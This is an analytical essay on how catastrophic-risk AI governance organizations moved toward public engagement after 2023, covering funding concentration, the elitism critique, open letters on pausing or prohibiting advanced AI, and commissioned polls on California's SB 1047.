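# The turn to public engagement in catastrophic-risk AI governance since 2023

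## Why these organizations avoided the public, and what critics said about it

Catastrophic-risk AI governance is work on laws, institutions and company rules meant to prevent AI from causing mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Much of it concerns superintelligence, AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who do this work usually say they work in "AI safety", a term also used by engineers who test systems for reliability and, increasingly, by researchers who study bias, fraud and privacy.

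Until 2023, most organizations in the field spoke to researchers, AI companies and government officials, and many of their staff thought public campaigning was useless or harmful. Since then they have published open letters, commissioned polls, briefed lawmakers and journalists, paid for videos, marched and joined election campaigns. Before they started, critics had already begun to argue that a small, well-funded and unrepresentative group decides which AI risks matter and what to do about them (the elitism critique). Going to the public looks like an answer to that criticism, but the same people may be taking the same priorities to new audiences who have no way to change those priorities. Judging which it was requires knowing what the field was like before, why it avoided the public, and what the critics objected to.

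### A small field with a few large donors

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) dates the academic study of human extinction to the early 2000s, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Other organizations in the field included the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in the United States, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which worked on the mathematics of controlling a superintelligence. The field was still tiny in 2022, when *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, put the number of people working directly on AI safety at about 300 by a strict count.

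Many of these people came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and others, sketches a typical path. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and keeps reading the forums' research in the evenings. Much of the field's thinking happened on these forums rather than in universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

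The money came from a handful of people who had made fortunes in technology. Cremer and Kemp list some of it in a footnote. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million at its start, and Vitalik Buterin, who made his money in cryptocurrency, supported a $25 million program there. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, co-founded the Cambridge center. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given the Oxford institute over $14 million and spent $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. By December 2021, its grants for potential risks from AI totaled $196 million, though some of that funded work on risks well short of extinction.

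Three years later, little had changed. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (Todd, 2025) estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which gives on Open Philanthropy's advice. Benjamin Todd had co-founded 80,000 Hours and was helping another fund choose its grants, so he knew the field's funding first-hand. Organizations that Good Ventures supported often got 80% of their budgets from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had only just begun to work with other people's money on any scale. Its first major partnership with funders beyond Good Ventures came in 2024 and concerned lead poisoning, according to its report *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*.

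When funding is this concentrated, one donor's change of mind can affect many groups. Todd reports that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high school students, and the "rationality community" around MIRI. He guesses that groups in such categories could access only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He also mentions that foundations cannot legally contribute to political campaigns, which may have affected the field's relations with the public more than any donor's preferences did. Foundation money tends to fund research, fellowships and policy papers.

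### The reasons for keeping quiet

Before 2023 the field relied almost wholly on an inside strategy, which seeks influence through jobs, research, advice and private meetings in companies and governments. It made little use of an outside strategy, which seeks influence by changing what the public thinks, says and demands. Wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade on nonprofits and grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, and the spending produced people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

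One reason these organizations kept quiet was fear of starting a race. If the public and politicians came to believe that superintelligence was possible and would confer enormous power, someone might rush to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written in 2026, describes this as a deliberate policy and calls it reasonable in hindsight, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. Such recollections can make a strategy look tidier than it was. But Cremer and Kemp found in 2021 that scholars in the field mostly regarded halting a dangerous technology as infeasible or impossible, and recommended developing protective technologies first. On that assumption the policy would have been sensible, because the public could not stop the technology and their attention might speed it up.

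The OpenAI example is weak evidence for avoiding the public, because the people whom Bostrom's book moved to found an AI company were technologists and investors, the audience that the inside strategy was built to reach. Nothing in the episode suggests that members of the general public, such as schoolteachers or union members, would have started a lab. The argument lost most of its force after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, since companies were by then openly racing to build AI and most people had heard of it.

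Fear of partisan polarization has been a more durable reason for avoiding the public. An inside strategy needs access to officials of both parties, and once an issue is identified with one party, the other tends to oppose it regardless of its merits. Climate change is the usual example in the United States. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that she had met two sorts of objection to involving the public. Some people were simply "rude and dismissive", while others worried that the issue would polarize, which she thought was slightly more reasonable. The same worry appeared in Washington in early 2024. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes a participant in a federal advisory meeting who feared that conservatives would come to see "AI safety"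 as another name for "woke AI".

These organizations also worried about their credibility. They wanted to persuade machine learning researchers, many of whom thought extinction talk was science fiction, and a crude public case could undo years of careful argument. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post first drafted in December 2022, warns that some newcomers left outreach events believing the conclusion but confused about the argument. It adds that bad arguments are unpersuasive, especially when the speaker cannot foresee the machine learning community's common objections. The post concerns recruitment, so it is only indirect evidence about mass campaigns, but if organizers worried this much about the quality of argument with interested students, they were probably also wary of slogans on placards. The commentator Anton Leicht still holds that a badly run popular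 movement could squander the field's expert standing.

Last, many insiders doubted that the public could contribute anything. Transformer bluntly describes their reasoning as seeing little point in explaining artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person across the board) to people who do not draft policy. They put more weight on long blog posts, closed meetings and money. MIRI was among the groups that had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction. In 2021, Cremer and Kemp remarked on a related attitude, noting that many people lament how risk-averse citizens are about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They concluded instead that if the public errs on the side of caution, it is hardly the obstacle to preventing a catastrophe.

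### The elitism critique

The critics did not work as a group, and they disagree about a good deal. Carla Zoe Cremer, at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp, at the Cambridge center, wrote as insiders. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, attacked the organizations from outside. Their objections concern who takes part, who pays, who sets the priorities and which harms count. These are separate objections, since an organization can fix one without changing the others.

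Cremer and Kemp followed the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. By that test they called the field "decidedly elitist". They also thought it elitist in the everyday sense, because it was based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, close to wealth, and analytic moral philosophers dominated its highest levels. They anticipated the objection that scholars only write papers and do not decide anything, and answered that the UN Secretary-General had taken up the field's ideas in a vision-setting report, that Boris Johnson had cited the philosopher Toby Ord while prime minister, and that a London think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government.

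Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, put the point more sharply and described EA as "an overwhelmingly white male group" with alarming influence. There is little data from the period. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 90% of 760 respondents were male, but it dates from 2007 and covers members of the World Transhumanist Association, who favor enhancing human beings through technology. They are a related group but a poor proxy for the staff of AI safety groups in 2021. The critics were also concerned about more than race and sex. At a workshop that the philosopher Seth Lazar co-organized, the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society noted that community advocacy groups, which may know a lot about how AI systems affect people, were hardly involved in AI safety work.

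Critics object to longtermist money partly because it buys attention. Ahmed's team began their study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving heavily to longtermist causes, shortly before his exchange collapsed. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that some computer science professors took grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation to free themselves from a semester's teaching and never asked what project the money served. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that EA and longtermist nonprofits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships that place people in congressional offices, and wondered how many other views of AI this crowded out.

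Funding might also discourage criticism. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a forum post announcing the 2021 paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over it, including over whether EA funders would stop supporting the two of them and their institutions. This shows that people feared retaliation, but not that any occurred. Even if no donor ever acts, the field has a problem when junior researchers have to argue about whether criticism will cost their institute its grants.

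Critics also raised conflicts of interest. In the 2024 book version of their paper *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp wrote that the field's outlook matched the interests of elites who were themselves adding to existential risk. Moskovitz and Tallinn, the two most important donors, were both early investors in the AI company Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some people in the field were also uneasy. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collects interviews, held from March 2023 to February 2024, in which prominent figures discussed topics including their community's mistakes. Transformer, describing a survey of 17 such experts, reports that being too insular was among the main answers. One of them, the researcher Daniel Filan, compared the situation in AI to a world in which people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

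Cremer and Kemp devote most of their paper to the most fundamental criticism, which concerns the field's priorities. They say the field inherited a "techno-utopian approach" based on three beliefs: transhumanism, strong longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. Few people hold even one of these. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family to which utilitarianism belongs. The beliefs then become part of how the field defines the problem. Bostrom's later typology counts any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. A humanity that lives equitably and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress therefore falls into the same category as one that dies in a nuclear war.

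That definition makes slowing technology a danger in its own right. Cremer and Kemp argue that this is why the field recommended research into safe AI but passed over moratoria, citizen surveys and democratic control. They asked who gets to propose recommendations and who gets to choose among them. In 2023, some of the groups that protested in the streets demanded a pause. The field has therefore moved towards its critics on moratoria, though this does not show that the public influenced the change.

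Ahmed and her co-authors explain how priorities can stay the same without anyone giving orders. They describe an "epistemic community", a set of people with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and trace its habits through four sites: web forums together with career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The four reinforce one another. Forums recruit readers, career advisers point them towards certain jobs, forecasts make those jobs look urgent, and prizes reward work on questions that forum members already consider important. Members move into companies, universities and policy organizations and take the same questions with them. The account fits what insiders say about themselves, although a similar one could describe many successful academic fields.

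Gebru and Torres go much further. In a 2024 paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes, they group seven movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, under one acronym, and argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On this view, the AI companies and the people warning about them share an origin, and talk of "safety" helps both escape accountability. Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be discussing AGI at all. DeepMind's founders did have ties to these circles before they started the company, but Torres's claim is nearly impossible to test. A label that covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it may also hide more than it explains. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative at all.

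The dispute over which harms count reached a wider audience in July 2023, when Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published the editorial "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science*. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) summarizes their argument that the prevailing technical agenda cannot settle who holds AI companies accountable, and that safety work has to consider wider social effects and the values of many kinds of people. "Sociotechnical" means that a system's safety depends on the institutions and people around it as well as on its code. Lazar and Nelson wrote that safe AI must avoid threats to human rights, social justice and democracy, among other things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude more generally in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that every effort to prevent harm from AI should be judged on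 its merits, without arbitrary lines between kinds of harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, told Albergotti that extinction and unfair bank loans are different problems and need different names. He suspected that the people broadening the term were trying to end efforts against extinction risk, a risk he thought most of them scorned. Nelson replied that the term had always been broad and that the British government had recently tried to narrow it. Yudkowsky is surely right that the two problems call for different technical work, but that doesn't mean the people who work on one of them should decide how much of a legislature's time each receives.

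### The case for a small group

Defenders of the old arrangement make a serious argument that starts with expertise. Whether a model can deceive its testers or help someone make a pathogen is a technical question that a public vote can't settle, just as we don't ask the public to certify aircraft. Nearly every cause gets most of its money and effort from people who care unusually strongly about it, so there is nothing sinister about that here, and others remain free to fund what they care about. Longtermists can add that a vote among the living leaves out everyone not yet born.

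Another reason was urgency. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may feel that there is no time to build public support. The leader of PauseAI UK, a protest group, has cited the British campaign against the slave trade as a hopeful model, but Transformer notes that twenty years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the act of 1807. The inside strategy was faster. Transformer credits it with transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a British institute that tests leading models, and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But rules that a few well-placed people obtain without public support can be lost when those people leave. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act.

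Cremer and Kemp dispute the argument from expertise. They cite theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. That result concerns model agents, and applying it to AI policy would require much more evidence. Their other argument seems better able to withstand objections from either camp. They argue that how much risk to accept for how much benefit is a question of values, and that knowing how neural networks work does not qualify anyone to answer it for everyone else. They are also wary of appeals to urgency, because governments have often used emergencies to escape democratic checks and human extinction would be the largest emergency anyone could declare.

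The critics were also unrepresentative of the public. They held posts at Oxford, Cambridge and the University of California, and one had run a White House office. Replacing one set of experts with another would therefore not answer the elitism critique, though the critics' backgrounds do not refute it.

### Mobilization and deliberation

One way to involve the public is mobilization, which means asking people to support a demand that organizers have already written. The organizers ask for a signature, a phone call, a march or a vote, and people can say yes, say no or ignore them. Felix de Simone, organizing director of PauseAI US, described this method to Transformer, saying that his group welcomes anyone worried about AI for any reason, provided that they agree with its proposed solutions. He said that a pause is popular and that the job is to "channel it into action".

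Deliberation means giving members of the public information and time to form their own recommendations. Organizers usually draw participants by lot, so that the group resembles the population, and let them hear and question experts who disagree. The participants discuss what they have heard, draft proposals and vote on them. Cremer and Kemp asked for roughly this process. They wanted policies for reducing existential risk to go through deliberative assemblies and then to a wider pool of citizens for approval, because citizens will bear the risk. Deliberation can also be controlled, by whoever chooses the question and the experts. It is slow too, so a group that has decided to go public and believes the risk is urgent has a reason to prefer mobilization.

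Four questions follow from the critique, and they fit a petition as well as an election campaign.

1. *Who wrote the demand?* This takes up the complaint about priorities. If the same few organizations drafted the text, a larger audience has not changed who sets the agenda.
2. *Who paid?* A campaign with a hundred thousand supporters may still depend on the donors who funded the research institutes.
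3. *Who took part?* Numbers matter here, and so does whether the participants differ from the people who were already in the field.
4. *Could the public's answers change the demand?* The dispute over harms belongs under this heading. If people say that they care more about jobs or surveillance than about extinction, the organizers can revise what they ask for, or they can look for a better way to sell it.

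The critics would not all judge these the same way. A pause endorsed by a well-run assembly might satisfy Cremer and Kemp, but probably not Gebru and Torres, who object to the picture of the future that makes a pause on superintelligence seem like the question to vote on.

Evidence on the fourth question is the hardest to find. When 70% of respondents agree with a proposal, the result doesn't show what the organizers would have done if only 30% had agreed. Better evidence is a draft that changed after people objected, an advance promise to abide by the result, or a recommendation that the sponsors published despite disliking it.

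## Open letters: from expert signatures to mass petitions

An open letter is the simplest form of mobilization, since a few people only have to write a text, collect signatures and publish the names. Three did much to bring catastrophic AI risk to public attention: a March 2023 letter asking for a pause, a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, and an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories became far more varied over those two and a half years. The texts are short, so it is fairly easy to check whether the demand changed too.

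### The pause letter, March 2023

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

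FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of it when asked to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). FLI advertised the signatures of over 1,800 CEOs and 1,500 professors. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Jaan Tallinn signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company did not, as Communications of the ACM noted. These signatories were mostly the kinds of people the inside strategy already reached, but they were now speaking publicly.

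Musk's signature led some people to suspect him of trying to slow a competitor, because he had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms. His foundation had also given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, called this suspicion "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

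The early list of signatories was unreliable. Someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added people who had never signed, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. FLI then tightened its checks, and its site now gives a total of 31,810 signatures.

No pause followed. Although the letter asked companies to pause, FLI's president, Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them. He described the companies as locked in a "race to the bottom". FLI had hoped to "channel the political will" for regulation. By its own account, the letter helped UNESCO press governments on the agency's AI ethics principles.

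### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

FLI opened the letter by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and cited twelve works in support. The alphabetical list begins with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. "Stochastic Parrots" calls language models parrots because, on its account, they string together likely words without understanding them. The four researchers disliked being cited alongside works like Bostrom's.

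DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published on March 31, agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, which *Stochastic Parrots* had proposed in 2021. But it said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. It blamed longtermism, which it called a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of systems already in use, in a passage quoted by *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*. The statement attributed harm to the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and argued that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Mitchell, who co-wrote it, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege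 that some of us don't have".

Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper meant only that its authors endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. This defense fails because that sentence contains "human-competitive intelligence", one of the phrases the four authors singled out as hype. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI had also cited, argued more convincingly that it is sensible to prepare for unlikely events with devastating consequences. In its FAQ, FLI listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms that concerned it, cited its support for the EU's AI Act, and said that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive".

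The charge that FLI ignored present harms was too strong. Propaganda and job losses are the first two dangers in the letter's list of questions, and the liability and watermarking measures it proposed would apply to ordinary products. But its main demand, the pause, would not have helped people treated unfairly by existing systems, because it would not have affected systems already on the market, as FLI's FAQ explained. Both sides could agree that all these harms matter and still disagree about which remedy should be the main demand.

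Critics wrote letters too. The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* mentions two, from Canadian artists and civil liberties groups, that attracted much less notice. In May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to warn about AI was widely covered, digital-rights advocates including Gebru objected, in a coalition letter published by Free Press, to a debate in which "only wealthy white men" decide what counts as a threat.

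FLI did respond to some extent. In October 2023, it issued a joint letter with the youth group Encode Justice, proposing three US policies on what the letter's title called "present harms and emerging threats". This is better evidence that FLI listened than an FAQ is, because the demand itself included a second organization's priorities. FLI didn't take this approach in its next big petition.

### The extinction statement, May 2023

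On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, calling for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement had no deadline or list of policies, and it did not require anyone in particular to act.

CAIS deliberately kept its statement on extinction risk short. Hendrycks told Roose (2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*) that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the exact risks and remedies, and that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message". CAIS first shared the text with a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI labs, where some employees signed. By the day of publication, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including the heads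 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive had criticized the pause letter for lacking technical nuance, then signed a one-sentence statement that was hardly more nuanced. The obstacle was probably the commitment rather than the lack of nuance, since a chief executive who signed the pause letter would have had to stop training the next model or explain why not, while signing the extinction statement required no change to the company's work.

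The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wanted to create "common knowledge", so that worried experts would know that others were worried and that the others knew it too. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced fears only in private, and he wanted to correct the impression that there were only "a handful of doomers". CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organization verified each signatory by email or personal contact. The 350 confirmed names are enough to refute the claim that only a handful of people were worried, but they don't show what most AI researchers thought.

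The statement, though, answered the elitism critique less well than the pause letter had. CAIS's release emphasized the signatories' authority, noting that they included the two most cited computer scientists and the writers of the standard textbooks. It treated the public as recipients of the warning. The public "deserves to know what the stakes are", Hendrycks said in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The release did call it crucial to address harms people were already suffering, but the one-sentence statement left them out. An essay in Scientific American countered that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were the real threat.

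VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind signed a rival statement on AI harms. When she shared the statement, Alondra Nelson cited her working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention. Tegmark had said nearly the same thing in March. This view is easy to agree on because it does not specify how to divide funding or legislative time between the two.

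The extinction statement did not commit its signatories to any action, so it is hard to judge whether they have kept to it. CAIS itself has since turned to mass petitioning. It plans to give lawmakers the signatures for the Team Human pledge, in which online video creators ask for a global slowdown.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a new, short statement on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

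The prohibition could be lifted only if both scientists and the public agreed, and even then the text would not oblige anyone to lift it. Neither of the 2023 texts had given the public a formal say of this kind. But FLI did not define "buy-in", or say who would measure it and in which countries. An opinion poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could easily produce different results.

FLI again had prominent signatories ready before it opened the list to everyone. Its launch release, now online as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak. It also names former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, the pope's AI adviser, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the actor Stephen Fry. The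 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The signatories did not all read the text the same way. In the release, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence, while Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's description leaves out the public's veto, whereas Bengio wanted the public to have "a much stronger say". Since two of the best-informed signatories differed this much about a single sentence, it is hard to know what the rest had in mind.

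Members of the public signed quickly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported over 15,000 signatures on the first day, and CAIS's newsletter later reported more than 50,000. FLI has since published two different totals. The statement's own page has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's list of open letters gives 134,015. The larger figure is probably the later one, because the list also includes a declaration from March 2026 and petition totals rarely fall, but it may also be out of date.

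No government has adopted the prohibition. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for the superintelligence race to slow. FLI's executive director welcomed this and asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). It is unclear whether the petition influenced those speeches.

### The demands of 2023 and 2025, clause by clause

The table compares FLI's two texts. The extinction statement has no clauses to compare.

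| | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | AI labs, then governments if the labs fail to | Not stated |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely |
| What ends it | The passage of time, with safety protocols due meanwhile | No automatic end; scientific consensus and public buy-in are both required first |
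| Verification | A public, verifiable pause and outside audits | Not stated |
| The public's role | None specified, but "unelected tech leaders" must not decide | A veto on lifting the prohibition |
| Other policies | Regulators, tracking of computing power, watermarking, liability, research funding and more | None |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, job losses, replacement by machines, loss of control | Economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and dignity, loss of control, national security risks, extinction |

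The halt demanded in 2025 was much longer than the one in 2023, but it covered much less. In 2023, FLI wanted companies to hold off on training their next models. Under the 2025 statement, a company can keep training larger models until somebody decides that the next one would be superintelligent, and the statement includes no test for deciding this. Mitchell had complained that even "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear. FLI could answer her by suggesting a limit on training computation, but superintelligence has no such obvious measure.

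FLI also dropped almost everything that the "Stochastic Parrots" statement had endorsed, including watermarking, liability and auditing. An introduction still mentions freedoms and economic harm, but as reasons to worry about superintelligence. Someone mainly concerned about today's hiring software would find less to support in the later text than in the earlier one.

The wider range of signatories probably caused these changes only indirectly. FLI presented signatories with a finished sentence, as it had in 2023, and there is no sign that Bannon or the evangelical leaders negotiated its terms. But organizers who want both Bannon and Rice to sign have to leave out whatever would put off either of them, and a long program of federal regulation might well do that. Hendrycks had already explained this method in 2023. Potential signatories can have some influence on a text before anyone contacts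 them, though mostly over what it omits.

The requirement for public buy-in is the best evidence for a change in substance. It comes close to Cremer and Kemp's argument that people who will bear a risk should help decide whether to accept it. FLI may have taken this idea from its critics or developed it from its own earlier line about unelected tech leaders. Either way, FLI chose the question on which the public gets a veto. People can refuse to let superintelligence go ahead, but they cannot use the veto to make surveillance or wages the top priority.

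### What a signature shows about consent

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked 37 expert signatories of the pause letter why they had signed, and summarized the answers in Communications of the ACM. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. They all thought that companies were deploying advanced AI dangerously fast, and they all worried about job losses. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to hurry regulators or alert the public. Some also objected to a small, homogeneous group designing systems for the whole world, an objection similar to the elitism critique but aimed at companies. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist who signed on the first day, told Shani Murray of UC Irvine that he doubted whether a real pause was possible.

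The 37 signatories who agreed to talk are not a random sample of the 31,810, but their answers show that a signature doesn't reliably indicate agreement with a letter's main demand, even when the signatory is an expert who presumably read it with care. FLI acknowledged this in its FAQ, saying that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent – that's OK". Partial agreement is fine for starting a conversation, but it is more of a problem when organizers later cite the total number of signatures as support for a specific policy.

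Signers also differ in how much they risk. A well-known scientist or politician risks their reputation, but an unknown person filling in a web form risks very little, and the organizers may not check who they are. When the superintelligence statement came out, plex (2025) observed in the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* that Ekō's version seemed to involve less checking and that its signatures were added to the same total.

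A petition also doesn't record how many people saw it and declined to sign, and its total depends heavily on publicity. In February 2024, FLI and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, published a letter about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. FLI lists 2,672 signatures for it, about a fiftieth of the number for its later petition on superintelligence. This difference doesn't show how much the public cares about superintelligence relative to those four threats combined.

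As petitions grow, more people may sign without knowingly agreeing to everything they are counted as supporting. Ekō is now collecting names for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which repeats the 2025 prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. Ekō's *The Human Statement* reports 340,000 signatures towards a target of one million, and its *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) says a million would be "a powerful public mandate". But the short text above the signature form on the latter page asks only that AI serve people and that governments hold powerful companies accountable. It does not mention superintelligence, so a person could sign without having considered a prohibition.

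If an AI company collected 134,015 signatures in favor of building superintelligence, FLI would surely deny that this amounted to strong public buy-in, and it would be right. By the same standard, FLI's own petition cannot establish that the public has consented to a prohibition. FLI could reply that people need to agree before someone exposes them to a risk of death, whereas nobody needs permission to ask for protection. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be, and the signatures do not strengthen it.

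## Commissioned polls and the fight over California's SB 1047

Unlike a petition, a poll also counts people who disagree, have no opinion or have never thought about the subject, so a decent survey of a thousand people is better evidence of what the public wants than FLI's 134,015 signatures. But whoever commissions a poll chooses the questions. In the summer of 2024, supporters of SB 1047 reported that voters favored the bill by about three to one, while opponents reported that more voters opposed it than supported it.

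### The AI Policy Institute and its first poll

Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur who had also researched catastrophic risk, launched the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023. In its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, AIPI said it wanted to "gauge and shape public opinion", use polling to become an authority in lawmakers' eyes, and press them to act. Its stated mission was to show that the public had valid concerns about AI. The release did not name AIPI's funders, so readers could not tell whether it depended on the same few donors as the rest of the field.

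An organization that both measures public opinion and tries to shape it will be tempted to ask questions that produce answers helpful to its cause. For its first poll, AIPI hired an established firm, YouGov, which surveyed 1,001 voters online from July 18 to 21, 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. According to the release, 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. Others repeated both figures, including *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a post about a separate 2023 survey.

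The 72% and 8% figures seem to come from different questions. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalog updated until January 2024, lists AIPI's results by question. After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". On a separate question about developing and deploying AI, 72% wanted to slow down and 12% wanted to go faster. AIPI apparently paired the 72% from the second question with the 8% from the first. The mistake hardly changes the picture, since few people wanted faster development on either question.

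YouGov also asked the same voters whether it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly, and 62% agreed while 26% disagreed. Fewer supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, with 49% in favor and 25% opposed. Support for slower AI therefore ranged from 49% to 82% within a single sample. It was lowest for the legally enforced pause, which was the most concrete proposal and the closest to what FLI had asked for in March.

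### Why pollsters got different answers

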